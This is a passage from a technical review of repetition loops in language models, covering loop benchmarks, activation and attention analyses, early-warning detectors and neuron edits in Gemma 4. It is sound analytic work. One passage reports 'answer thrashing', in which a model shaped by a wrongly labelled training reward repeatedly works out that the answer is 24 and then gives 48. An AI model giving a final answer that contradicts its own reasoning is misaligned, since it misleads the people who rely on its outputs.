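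Duan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, a group of one or more sentences repeats more than a set number of times.

Duan and colleagues set the threshold for a numerical loop at 500 because, they write, no task needs more than 500 digits. However, one of their printed examples asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and counts as a numerical loop if the model uses one token per digit. The published rates don't show how often this happened, so statement loops are better evidence that a model is stuck.

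The table gives the percentage of LoopBench tasks that ended in each kind of loop. Base models have only learned to predict text, instruction-tuned models have also learned to follow requests, and reasoning models have learned to write out long chains of thought before they answer. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and a low temperature makes sampling close to greedy decoding.

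| Model | Type | Temperature 0.1 (numerical / statement) | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 31 / 61 | 17 / 45 | 15 / 4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 21 / 45 | 14 / 36 | 11 / 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 33 / 8 | 26 / 4 | 18 / under 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reasoning | 20 / 33 | 28 / 13 | 39 / 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 50 / 1 | 25 / under 1 | 19 / under 1 |
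| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 39 / 3 | 21 / 2 | 20 / under 1 |

Numerical loops occur in every type of model, while statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. Raising the temperature removes most statement loops, but numerical loops often remain, and in Phi-4-reasoning they become more common. Temperature may not be the only cause of these changes, because Duan and colleagues also let the models choose from more tokens at higher temperatures.

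The open models ran with a repetition penalty of 1.1 at every temperature. The penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, so the models might loop more without it. It may do little against numerical loops, because once all ten digits have appeared, it lowers the scores of all ten.

Closed models looped less than open ones. With thinking modes on, the rates of numerical and statement loops were 4% and 0.3% for Claude Opus 4.1, 5% and 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 19% and 5% for MiMo-V2-Flash, the highest in this group. The closed models ran with their developers' default settings, so we can't compare them exactly with the open ones. LoopBench consists of tasks chosen because they cause loops. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, almost none of the closed models looped.

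All the models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave quite differently, though at least some open models from 2026 still loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tested Google's Gemma 4 models on requests for long factual lists. The smallest model looped in seven of eight runs when asked for the 88 constellations. In one run, its first 47 entries were mostly correct, but entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans". This is a soft loop in the study's terms, because the numbering continues while the content repeats. On six further prompts, the four Gemma models looped in 46 of 384 runs (12%).

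Researchers disagree about whether larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping. Pipis and colleagues found a clear one on AIME problems under greedy decoding, where R1-Distill-Qwen looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. On LoopBench, larger models in the same family also looped less. At a temperature of 0.6, the two kinds of loop together affected 62% of tasks at 7 billion parameters, 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. For Qwen3, the rates were 29%, 27% and 31% at 8, 14 and 32 billion. So size seems to matter in some families, but the differences between families are larger.

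### What changes in the activations

Duan and colleagues examined two models closely, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. They first measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is how uncertain the model is about what comes next. A fifty-fifty choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The entropy rises and falls irregularly during normal reasoning, but when a loop begins, it drops sharply towards zero and stays there.

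Duan and colleagues then compared activations at the same token in successive cycles. For example, if every cycle of a statement loop contains a paragraph that opens with "But", the activations at that word can be compared with those from the cycle before. As the loop continues, the cosine similarity between the two activation vectors rises to nearly 1, and the distance between them falls to almost zero. They call this a state collapse, and it happens in many layers.

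They also trained classifiers to tell looping activations from normal ones. The classifiers received the average activation over each sentence for statement loops and the activation at each token for numerical loops. A linear classifier was correct at least 99% of the time for both models and both kinds of loop, and more complicated classifiers did no better.

For the last analysis, Duan and colleagues averaged each sentence's activations in the final layer and used k-means, which groups nearby points, to sort the sentences of an answer into 200 clusters. They then followed the cluster labels in sentence order. In their plots, the labels begin to repeat in a regular order before the text repeats word for word. At this stage, the sentences differ in wording but express much the same thing. For example, one cluster contained "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem".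 Duan and colleagues conclude that the model is already trapped in a "semantic attractor" before its text starts to repeat.

### Would repeated text produce the same activations?

These results come from comparing looping passages with normal ones, which differ in their text as well as in whether the model is stuck. Repeated text alone can produce several of these results.

Take again a context with a 1,000-token prompt and n copies of a 20-token sentence, and an attention head that attends equally to every token. If p is the average vector the head reads from the prompt and r is the average it reads from the sentence, its output is

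(1000·p + 20n·r) / (1000 + 20n)

Suppose p and r have the same length and are at right angles. The output turns by at most 1.15 degrees from one copy to the next, so the cosine similarity between successive outputs stays above 0.999. The distance between successive outputs shrinks from 0.027 to 0.003 times the length of p over the first 100 copies. By both measures the state seems to have stopped changing, yet the output turns by 62 degrees in total over those 100 copies. Comparing each output only with the one before misses this slow drift, so it would be better to compare it with the first and final outputs as well.

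The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence, so the similarity would be the same if we pasted in 100 copies and the model only read them. Entropy can also fall when the model isn't generating the loop. In Chen and Wang's tests, models that only read repeated text usually became almost certain of the next token.

A classifier can also succeed by recognizing the text. Looping sentences express doubt more often than normal ones, and the activations reflect what a sentence means. Once a loop is established, a simple program that searches for repeated sentences could detect it without any activations.

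The cluster analysis is more informative, because it finds a pattern before the text repeats exactly. But an answer with 600 sentences and 200 clusters must return to an earlier cluster at least 400 times, so only the regular order of the returns is evidence of a cycle. The clusters also come from the whole answer, including the loop, so earlier sentences that resemble the looping ones are likely to receive the same labels. Since these sentences already repeat the same ideas, someone reading the text might notice the repetition just as early. We could check this by clustering the sentences with a separate text-embedding model, which doesn't use the first model's activations. Duan and colleagues used a detector to test the separate question of whether activations can give a useful warning.

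To separate the effects of repeated text from those of being stuck, we need a control in which the text repeats but the model isn't stuck. We could paste copies of a sentence into contexts that make the model stop repeating, for instance after a request to write the sentence exactly fifty times. We would match these contexts to real loops in prompt length, sentence length and number of copies, then measure the similarity between cycles and let the model continue. Replaying a real loop to the same model wouldn't work as a control, because it would only reproduce the original activations.

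If the activations are just as similar from one repetition to the next when the model later stops repeating itself, the repeated text is enough to explain the similarity. If they are consistently more similar in real loops, they contain some information about being stuck. Even that wouldn't show that the loop is an attractor, because testing for one requires disturbing the activations and checking whether they return to the loop.

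### How loops begin

Duan and colleagues suggest that statement loops begin when the model can't solve a problem but keeps attempting it. It then writes more and more sentences that start with words such as "But" and "Wait", which Duan and colleagues call high-entropy tokens because the model's predictions are uncertain at these points. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal answers, both the number of these words and their share of the model's attention were highest just before the loop began.

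They conclude that a shift in attention triggers the loop, but the share of attention on these words could rise merely because there are more of them. If each word receives 0.5% of the attention, ten receive 5% and twenty receive 10%, even though the attention to each word hasn't changed. Attention per word would be a better measure.

Numerical loops seem to begin differently. A calculation can correctly produce a long run of zeros or a repeating decimal. The run gradually fills the recent context, and the model continues the pattern past the point where it should have stopped.

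Pipis and colleagues offer two explanations for repetition, both based on what the model has failed to learn. They tested both with small transformers trained from scratch to navigate a graph in which several paths lead out from a central point but only one leads to the goal.

Suppose the training examples take the correct path 70% of the time and go back to the start the other 30%. If there are five paths and the model can't learn which one is correct, its best strategy is to assign a probability of 14% to each path and 30% to going back. Greedy decoding picks the most probable move, so it goes back, arrives at the same choice, and goes back again. This happens whenever there are three or more indistinguishable paths. A transformer with 85 million parameters behaved this way. It reached the goal in only 5% of greedy runs, although choosing a path at random would have succeeded 20% of the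 time.

This could explain why reasoning models return to easy steps, such as restating a known fact, when the next useful step is hard to learn. It also fits the finding that harder problems cause more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the reasoning of the larger QwQ-32B, looped on 51% of attempts at hard AIME problems and 13% of attempts at easy ones.

The other explanation doesn't require a hard step. In this version of the task, the training examples show random choices of path, with a return to the start and another try after each wrong choice. The trained transformer gave the paths almost equal probabilities, but with small errors that tended to persist from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding magnifies these errors because it always takes the path with the highest probability, even if its lead is small. The transformer reached the goal in 44% of greedy runs, compared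 with about 99% when it sampled.

Copying its earlier choices might explain part of the transformer's repetition, but not all of it. Its most probable path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, and its second most probable path was the same on 60%. Greedy decoding never takes the second path, so the model had no earlier choice of that path to copy. Pipis and colleagues describe a similar case on an AIME problem, where OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

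They also gave QwQ-32B the text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before its final loop on another problem. Under greedy decoding, QwQ-32B made progress and didn't loop. In this example, the text alone didn't force a loop, and the difference came from the models' weights. The experiment doesn't show whether QwQ-32B could have escaped a loop already under way.

### Attention to the first and most recent tokens

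To explain why a loop continues once it has begun, Duan and colleagues point to a pattern they call V-shaped attention, in which the model attends mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The first tokens, called attention sinks, often receive a great deal of attention whatever they contain. As the loop fills the recent context, the model attends mostly to copies of the loop, which makes another copy more likely.

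However, models also show V-shaped attention when they write normally, so the pattern can't distinguish a loop from normal writing. We should also expect repeated text to receive more attention as it takes up more of the context. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but these measurements don't show that attention causes the loop to continue.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how attention could sustain a loop. For each new token, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the stored key of every earlier token. The resulting scores determine how much the head attends to each token. Most current models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so the score depends on the contents of the query and key and on the distance between the two tokens, but not on where in the text they occur.

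Suppose a model repeats itself every P tokens, and its queries and keys are the same as they were P tokens earlier. Corresponding query-key pairs are also the same distance apart, so the attention scores repeat with the loop. If an attention head attends only to recent tokens, its output repeats too. Xu and colleagues prove that if the queries and keys are only approximately periodic, the scores are also approximately periodic.

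This shows that a loop can be self-consistent, since repeated text produces the attention pattern that could lead to more of the same text. It doesn't show that the loop is an attractor, because the cycle of the linear network a′ = b, b′ = −a was also self-consistent but not an attractor. Xu and colleagues argue that the loop is stable if small disturbances shrink, but they assume that disturbances shrink instead of measuring whether they do. The first part of their argument also applies to text that the model only reads, so it helps explain why states become similar in any repeated text.

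They also suggest that some memory-saving methods make loops worse. H2O keeps the cache entries that have received the most attention and deletes others, so when a loop attracts attention, its entries stay in the cache. They tested this on their own benchmark, also called LoopBench but unrelated to the one by Duan and colleagues. In one set of prompts, they ask the model to draft, correct and expand a text, then repeat the process.

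On these prompts, Qwen3-1.7B looped in 93.5% of runs with its full cache and 99.8% with H2O. Llama3.2-1B looped in 94.7% and 100%. But StreamingLLM, which keeps the first tokens and a recent window regardless of attention, raised the rates to 97.2% and 98.4%. More than half of the increase with H2O could therefore come from losing older context and have nothing to do with which entries attract attention. The prompts also ask for repetition, so some of these loops may reflect a model following its instructions. (Xu and colleagues' main contribution is a method that deletes repeated entries from the cache to end a loop.)

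### Induction heads and repetition neurons

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, provide a more specific way for attention to continue a pattern. If a text contains "Volans" after "48." and the model has just written another "48.", an induction head makes "Volans" more likely to come next. First, an attention head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it. The induction head then uses this information to find a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and copies it.

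This ability is useful for names, quotations and code, but every repetition gives the head another match. Suppose the context again has a 1,000-token prompt and n copies of a 20-token sentence, and the head gives each matching token 50 times as much weight as any other. The matches receive 5% of its attention after one copy, 42% after 20 copies and 63% after 100. The share approaches a limit of about 72% because each new copy also adds 19 tokens that don't match. The model's confidence would therefore grow quickly at first and then level off, although its state would keep changing slightly.

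Repetition can also involve single neurons in the feedforward blocks. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* cites 2025 work by Hiraoka and Inui, who identified "repetition neurons" and showed that changing their activity changed the probability of repeated tokens. With Doan, they later studied how these neurons relate to induction heads. The two explanations are compatible, since an induction head could find the token to copy and the neurons could then make it more probable.

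The Gemma study looked for such neurons by estimating how silencing a neuron would change the probability of the next looping token. The estimate multiplies the neuron's activity by the slope of the token's log probability with respect to that activity. For example, if the activity is 2 and the slope is 0.3, silencing the neuron should lower the log probability by about 0.6, which multiplies the probability by 0.55. Neurons with large estimates are candidates for sustaining the loop.

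The candidate neurons differed from one loop to another. The researchers recorded six loops in each model and ranked the neurons separately for each loop. Even between loops from the same prompt, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.06 in one model and 0.12 in another, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The layer with the strongest effect also varied. Editing a few selected neurons reduced looping, but the researchers conclude that they haven't found a universal loop circuit. Recording a few neurons because they were active in one loop may therefore not be enough to detect the next one.

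Repetition can also break down on its own, as when a model that should keep repeating a token drifts to other text. The study cites Yona and colleagues (2025), who traced this failure to the mechanism behind attention sinks.

### A learned habit of continuing loops

Pipis and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn from its training data to become more confident as a loop continues. For the graph task with the hard step, they replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only went back and forth between the start and the central point. After training on this mixture, the transformer's probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. A transformer trained without these walks also looped, but its probability of going back stayed roughly constant.

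So at least in this task, attention isn't enough to make a loop strengthen itself, and the training data also matter. A transformer that has seen a few endless loops in training can learn that text which has looped for a while will probably keep looping. Web text probably contains some documents with such loops. The transformers in this experiment were tiny and their task was artificial, so we can't tell how much of the effect in large models comes from such documents.

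### What developers report

Pipis and colleagues note that most providers of reasoning models, including those of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping. They consider this a stopgap, because the model still hasn't learned which step to take. In the version of the graph task with a hard step and some exploration of wrong paths, a transformer sampled at a temperature of 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the task perfectly.

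In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes a related behaviour called "answer thrashing", in which the model alternates between two answers. In the published example, the model repeatedly calculates that the area of a triangle is 24 and then answers 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", states several times that the answer is 24, and finally answers 48.

The correct answer to the problem was 24, but the training data wrongly listed it as 48, so training rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic's researchers traced the output "48" to a feature, a pattern in the activations associated with a particular concept or action. They interpret this feature as "say 48", and it was already active while the model was reading the problem. They conclude that the model had memorized the wrong answer.

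Answer thrashing differs from an ordinary repetition loop in that the wording changes and the model eventually finishes. In the attention-based explanations of ordinary loops, the model becomes more likely to repeat itself as the copies accumulate. In answer thrashing, the tendency to write 48 seems to come from the problem statement, which stays in the context throughout. If so, deleting the recent text might end an ordinary loop but wouldn't remove the conflict between the two answers.

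Anthropic also found that a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing. This feature wouldn't be a reliable sign of being stuck, because it was also active in many long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress. A feature associated with frustration was active in some cases of thrashing and while the model struggled with an integral, where the different approaches it tried kept leading back to I = I. Anthropic reports that it didn't see this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

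## Can activations give warning before a loop begins?

Predicting a loop would let us stop or redirect the model before it repeated anything. The prediction can use only what the model has written so far. Duan and colleagues made their cluster plots from finished answers, so they also built a detector that runs during generation. It covers only statement loops, because calculations often require long runs of digits.

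### Adding up weak evidence

The detector works through an answer one sentence at a time.

1. It averages the final-layer activations over the tokens of sentence i, which gives a vector h(i).
2. It computes a score x(i) = w·h(i) + b. The weights w and the constant b come from the linear classifier that separates looping sentences from normal ones, and a positive score means that the sentence resembles a looping one.
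3. It updates a running total, S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + x(i) − r), where r is the average score in normal runs and S starts at 0.
4. It raises an alarm once S has stayed above a threshold for p sentences in a row.

This is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, a standard way to detect a shift in the average of a noisy series. One suspicious sentence is weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over several in a row. Because the running sum S can't fall below zero, a long stretch of normal text doesn't delay a later alarm.

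Here is an invented example with r = −1, a threshold of 4 and p = 3.

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Total S | Sentences in a row above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
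| 11 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3: alarm |

Sentence 3 pushes the total over the threshold, but only briefly. From sentence 7 on, the scores are lower than sentence 3's but stay above r, and the alarm comes at sentence 11. If the text starts repeating word for word at sentence 15, the warning is four sentences early.

With p = 1, a passing spike would trigger the alarm at sentence 3. The alarm would still count as a success, with a lead of twelve sentences, because this run happens to end in a loop.

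### How many loops the detector catches

Duan and colleagues set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total S in held-out normal runs, and p at 3 to 5, depending on the model. They then tested eight reasoning models on LoopBench under greedy decoding, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal runs for each.

The alarm came before verbatim repetition in 64% to 76% of the looping runs, but it also went off in 24% to 34% of the normal runs. When it came early, the average lead was about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, or roughly 37 to 51 sentences. With 50 runs, a rate of 76% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

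Without the persistence rule (p = 1), the detector caught 72% to 86% of loops early but gave false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal runs. Depending on the model, the rule lowered the false alarm rate by 12 to 34 percentage points and the early detection rate by 6 to 14. Some of the lost detections may have been lucky, like the alarm at sentence 3.

The false alarm rates are surprisingly high for a threshold set this way. Duan and colleagues calibrated each model's threshold on 50 normal runs and set it above the highest total among them. If the normal test runs were similar, a new run would have about a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding that highest total, so we would expect false alarms in less than 2% of normal runs.

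Differences in length could explain part of this gap. Since r is the average normal score, the steps x − r average zero in normal text, and S drifts with nothing to pull it back. If the steps are independent, the typical height of S grows with the square root of the number of sentences, so a run four times as long reaches about twice as high. CUSUM detectors usually set r between the normal average and the average after the change, so that S falls back towards zero in normal text.

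### Recognizing a loop and predicting one

For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the classifier used to compute the score separated looping sentences from normal ones with 99.8% accuracy. The detector built on it caught 76% of loops early, with 28% false alarms. The classifier was trained on established loops, but forecasting a loop relies on earlier sentences, which may look much more like normal reasoning.

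*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule can detect loops almost perfectly without ever giving advance warning of them. One of the paper's comparison rules scores the last token the budget allows as 1 and every other token as 0. In the paper's data, looping responses always reach the limit and normal ones rarely do, so this rule has an AUROC of at least 0.998. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen looping response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.) But the rule responds only after the loop has used up the budget, which is too late for a warning.

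Their own detectors are linear probes, which compute a score at each token from all the units in one layer. They trained the probes to respond from 256 tokens before a loop began. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the loops, and people checked its labels for every test-set response that reached the token limit.

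De Negri and colleagues set each alarm threshold so that at most 5% of normal responses in a validation set would trigger the alarm. They also calculated how often randomly placed alarms would come before the loop began, under the same 5% limit.

| Model | First alarm before onset | Same, for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before onset |
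| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after onset |

All three probes had an AUROC above 0.99, including the one for Mistral, whose alarms mostly came too late.

We can't compare these leads directly with the 1,300 to 1,900 tokens from Duan and colleagues because the two papers define the onset of a loop differently. De Negri and colleagues place it at the first occurrence of the passage that later repeats, while Duan and colleagues place it where verbatim repetition starts. By then, a reasoning model may have been rewording the same few ideas for many sentences, so some of Duan and colleagues' early alarms may come after the model has already begun to loop.

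Even an alarm before the first occurrence may partly reflect how long the response had run, because loops in Apertus and Llama usually began later than the point where a normal response would have ended. On programming and medical questions, which the probes had not seen in training, the share of loops with an early alarm fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

De Negri and colleagues also tried training small additional weights in the layers up to the probe. This requires a second pass through those layers, because the model that writes the text must stay unchanged. In Apertus, the share of tokens flagged rose from 19% to 52% in the last 256 tokens before the onset, but it also rose from 6% to 35% in earlier tokens. The share of loops with an alarm before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%, so most of the new flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm.

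### How many alarms are right?

Duan and colleagues used balanced test sets, but loops are usually much rarer than normal runs. When most runs are normal, even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the model loops. For the 14B model, the detector catches 76% of loops early and gives false alarms on 28% of normal runs. If 5% of 1,000 runs loop, it catches 38 of the 50 loops and gives 266 false alarms, so one in eight alarms is correct. If 37% loop, it catches 281 of the 370 loops and gives 176 false alarms, so about six in ten are correct.

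Both loop rates are realistic for this model. At a temperature of 0.6, it fell into statement loops on 37% of LoopBench tasks, but on only 6% to 7% of problems from AIME 2025 and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The calculation assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same on other tasks and at other temperatures. If 5% of runs loop, the false alarm rate would have to drop to 4% for half the alarms to be right.

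The table repeats the calculation for the probes from De Negri and colleagues, using the loop rates they observed.

| Detector and model | Loops per 1,000 runs | Caught early | False alarms | Share of these alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, 14B, few loops | 50 | 38 | 266 | 13% |
| Duan and colleagues, 14B, many loops | 370 | 281 | 176 | 61% |
| De Negri and colleagues, Apertus | 32 | 21 | 54 | 28% |
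| De Negri and colleagues, Llama | 78 | 46 | 50 | 48% |
| De Negri and colleagues, Mistral | 86 | 22 | 48 | 32% |

The 28% figure may be acceptable if an alarm only starts a closer check of the text. If the software instead abandons every response that triggers an alarm, it would lose about 5% of the normal Apertus responses to prevent loops in 2% of all responses.

### What the text alone can tell us

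The simplest detectors count repeated passages. The Gemma study, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, flags an output if it ends in a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row. It also flags four consecutive lines that are identical apart from their list numbers. People who didn't know the detector's results checked 81 outputs. By their labels, 88% of the flagged outputs were loops, and the detector had flagged 82% of the loops.

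Xu and colleagues detect loops during generation using the text and the model's confidence. Their detector measures the share of distinct tokens in the recent text, how well that text compresses, and how many tokens in a row the model was almost certain of. It raises an alarm only when enough of these three signs are present and there is also evidence that the text has stopped adding anything new or that its end matches the passage just before it. These conditions keep the detector from reacting to harmless repetition, but they also delay the alarm until after the loop has begun.

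De Negri and colleagues compared their probes with several such rules. One measures how much of the recent text repeats word sequences from earlier in that text. Its first alarm came before the onset in 30% of loops for Apertus, 36% for Llama and 20% for Mistral, only slightly more often than random alarms did. Rules based on the model's confidence did worse than random alarms, because confidence rises only once the model is copying the previous cycle.

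The same repetition rule, however, works very well for stopping a loop after it starts. Its median alarm came 148 to 231 tokens after the onset, while loops typically ran for about 3,000 tokens or more before reaching the limit. Stopping at the alarm would save over 90% of the tokens in a typical loop. In Apertus, the probe's median alarm came only about 320 tokens sooner. Early warning is much more useful if we want to redirect the model before repeated text fills its context.

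De Negri and colleagues did not train these text rules, and none of the rules responds to meaning. The probes have both advantages, so the comparison doesn't show that the activations contain anything the text lacks. A fairer test would train a separate language model to predict loops from the text so far. For the reasoning models that Duan and colleagues studied, even a count of sentences starting with "Wait" or "But" would be worth trying, since these words become more common before a statement loop. Duan and colleagues compared their detector only with a version without persistence.

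### Other detectors that use hidden states

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's reasoning at the blank lines and applies a linear classifier to the final-layer state of the single token that marks each break. It cuts off the reasoning after the classifier flags two paragraphs in a row, or five if they are very short.

Under greedy decoding, the classifier was right for 90% to 94% of paragraphs from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, depending on the test set. At a temperature of 0.6, its accuracy stayed about the same on two of the four sets but fell to 78% on AIME 2025.

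This classifier detects loops already under way, because of how Xie and colleagues labelled its training data. They used a text-embedding model to find paragraphs almost identical to earlier ones, then marked everything before the first sustained run of repeats as normal and everything after it as looping. The classifier therefore learned to give low scores to the paragraphs that lead up to a loop.

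One example from Xie and colleagues shows how late the classifier's score can rise. The score was about 10⁻¹⁰ when the model wrote that its step-by-step addition gave 9997, and only 0.00004 when it wrote nearly the same sentence 46 paragraphs later. When the model returned to the same confusion after another 175 paragraphs, the score was 1.000. These scores require only that activations change as repeats accumulate, so they don't establish Xie and colleagues' description of the model as "self-aware" of its repetition.

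They could have used the embedding model as the detector. They consider this too slow to run during generation because each paragraph is compared with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of paragraphs. But when they labelled the training data, they looked back at most 100 paragraphs, and the same limit during generation would keep the number of comparisons per paragraph constant.

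De Negri and colleagues summarize other attempts from 2025 and 2026. Yu and colleagues detect loops from the similarity of feedforward activations across all layers. Oladri, Jawahar and Mohamed predict whether a reasoning model will exhaust its token budget, but with an AUROC of only 0.61. Zhang and colleagues track attention, and their score, averaged over many responses, rises before the recorded onset. However, this average can rise even if most individual responses give no usable warning. They also induced their loops with adversarial prompts or questions that lacked a necessary premise.

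### How many units does a detector need?

All the probes described here use every unit in a layer, or at least a full layer's average, which is 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. None of these studies varies the number of recorded units or applies delay embedding to predict loops, although others may have.

De Negri and colleagues compared different layers. In Apertus, AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer they read, but the share of tokens flagged just before the loop began was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. Of the 32 layers, the best was the 15th for Apertus and Llama and the 5th for Mistral. Duan and colleagues used only the final layer, as did Xie and colleagues, so both groups may have missed a stronger signal in the middle of the network.

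The Gemma study reduced looping by editing as few as one neuron in its smallest model and 1,062 in its largest. Predicting a loop might require monitoring more or fewer neurons than that. The highest-ranked neurons also differed from loop to loop, so a detector would probably need neurons chosen using data from many loops.

Sparse features are another way to reduce the number of inputs. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Yao and colleagues (2025) used such features to find and weaken repetition in particular layers, according to Xie and colleagues. A warning system might need to monitor only a few features, but computing them still requires the whole layer's activations.

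According to random-projection theory, a few hundred units may preserve the distances between activity patterns, but they can give warning of a loop only if those distances are large compared with the ordinary variation in text. If every unit is 0.1 standard deviations more active before a loop than in normal text, and the units vary independently, the average of M units differs between the two cases by 0.1 × √M of its own standard deviations. With normally distributed variation and a 5% false-alarm rate, a single reading of that average would detect 26% of coming loops with 100 units, 64% with 400, and 99% with 1,600.

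Even slight correlations between units limit how much recording more units can help. If every pair of units has a correlation of 0.01, the separation can't exceed one standard deviation, and the detector can't catch more than 26% of loops however many units we record. Taking more readings over time might help if the shared variation changes faster than the model approaches the loop.

We could test which case applies by recording whole layers from several models, marking the onset of each loop by hand, and training probes on random subsets of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 units. We would draw many subsets of each size and also try random mixtures of all the units. To test delay embedding, we could compare 30 units at ten successive times with 300 units at one time. Both give the probe 300 numbers, so any difference would come from using history instead of more units.

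We should compare the probe with a detector that uses only length, a repetition count, and a trained text model, all with the same limit on false alarms. We should also compare looping and normal responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the probe could succeed by recognizing hard problems, which cause more loops, without any information about what the model is about to do.

We should hold out some tasks and models while developing the detector. We can't transfer a probe's weights to a held-out model, because that model's units have different roles. Instead, we would fix the layer's relative depth, the number of units and the delays, then train only the weights on the new model.

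Most of the effort would go into collecting enough loops. On the programming and medical questions, Apertus looped in only 24 of about 12,000 responses. If a detector caught 60% of those 24 loops, the standard error would be 10 percentage points, too large to tell whether 300 units were better than 100. With 400 loops, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, but collecting that many at the same loop rate would take about 200,000 responses.

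## Does the model return to the loop after it is disturbed?

An attractor pulls activity back after a small push, so we can test whether a loop is an attractor by pushing the model's state slightly and checking whether it returns to the loop. Researchers have disturbed looping models by changing their weights, deleting part of the cache, and altering the text, but these methods don't all test the same thing.

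A push distinguishes the tanh network's attracting cycle from the linear network's neutral one because it leaves the update rule F unchanged. Changing the weights can't replace a push, since new weights give a new F, which may have different attractors. For example, multiplying all the weights by 0.4 would make activity die away in both networks.

### Editing the weights of Gemma 4

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* permanently edited four Gemma 4 models. For each model, the researchers ranked components by how strongly they supported a recorded loop. They then tried many edits on eight prompts that ask for lists, and kept small edits that removed most loops without lowering benchmark scores much. They tested these edits on six other prompts with new random seeds.

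In this held-out test, loops fell from 46 to 12 of 384 runs. As a control, the researchers also made five random edits to each model, with the same kind of change to the same number of components in the same layers. The last column of the table shows how many of these had no more loops than the chosen edit, with the model's thinking mode on and off. (The 26B model's layers each contain 128 small blocks called experts, and only a few of them process each token.)

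| Model | Chosen edit | Loops in 96 runs | Random edits that did as well (on / off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron's output reversed, another's tripled | 6 → 1 | 4 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| E4B | 3 neurons silenced | 18 → 2 | 0 of 5 / 0 of 5 |
| 26B | 3 of 3,840 experts switched off | 9 → 6 | 2 of 5 / 4 of 5 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons silenced | 13 → 3 | 0 of 5 / 4 of 5 |

The random edits' success in E2B with thinking on and in 31B with thinking off means little, because the original models had no loops in those runs. Their success matters in the 26B model, where they left 5.6 loops on average and the chosen edit left six, so the ranking seems to have added nothing.

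In the 31B model with thinking on, silencing the 1,062 chosen neurons left 3 of 13 loops, while silencing random sets of the same size in that layer left about 8. The chosen neurons clearly mattered more than others, but silencing any 1,062 neurons in the layer may remove some loops.

Four of the six held-out prompts were paraphrases of prompts used to choose the edits, and all the loops occurred on those four. When the researchers allowed for variation between prompts, the 95% interval for the overall reduction was 1.8 to 18 percentage points, and the interval for each model included zero.

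### What the edits show about causes

When a chosen edit affects looping more than random edits do, as in E4B, we can conclude that the edited neurons influence whether the model loops. Other neurons may also contribute to the loop. In E2B, silencing the three neurons in one layer that most supported the loop left 4 of the original 13 loops. In those four runs, the model still got stuck on the name of a constellation, but the name differed between runs.

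The study's title refers to an edit that reverses a single neuron in E2B. The edit removed all 13 loops on the prompts used to choose it. On the held-out prompts, it fixed five of the six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four.

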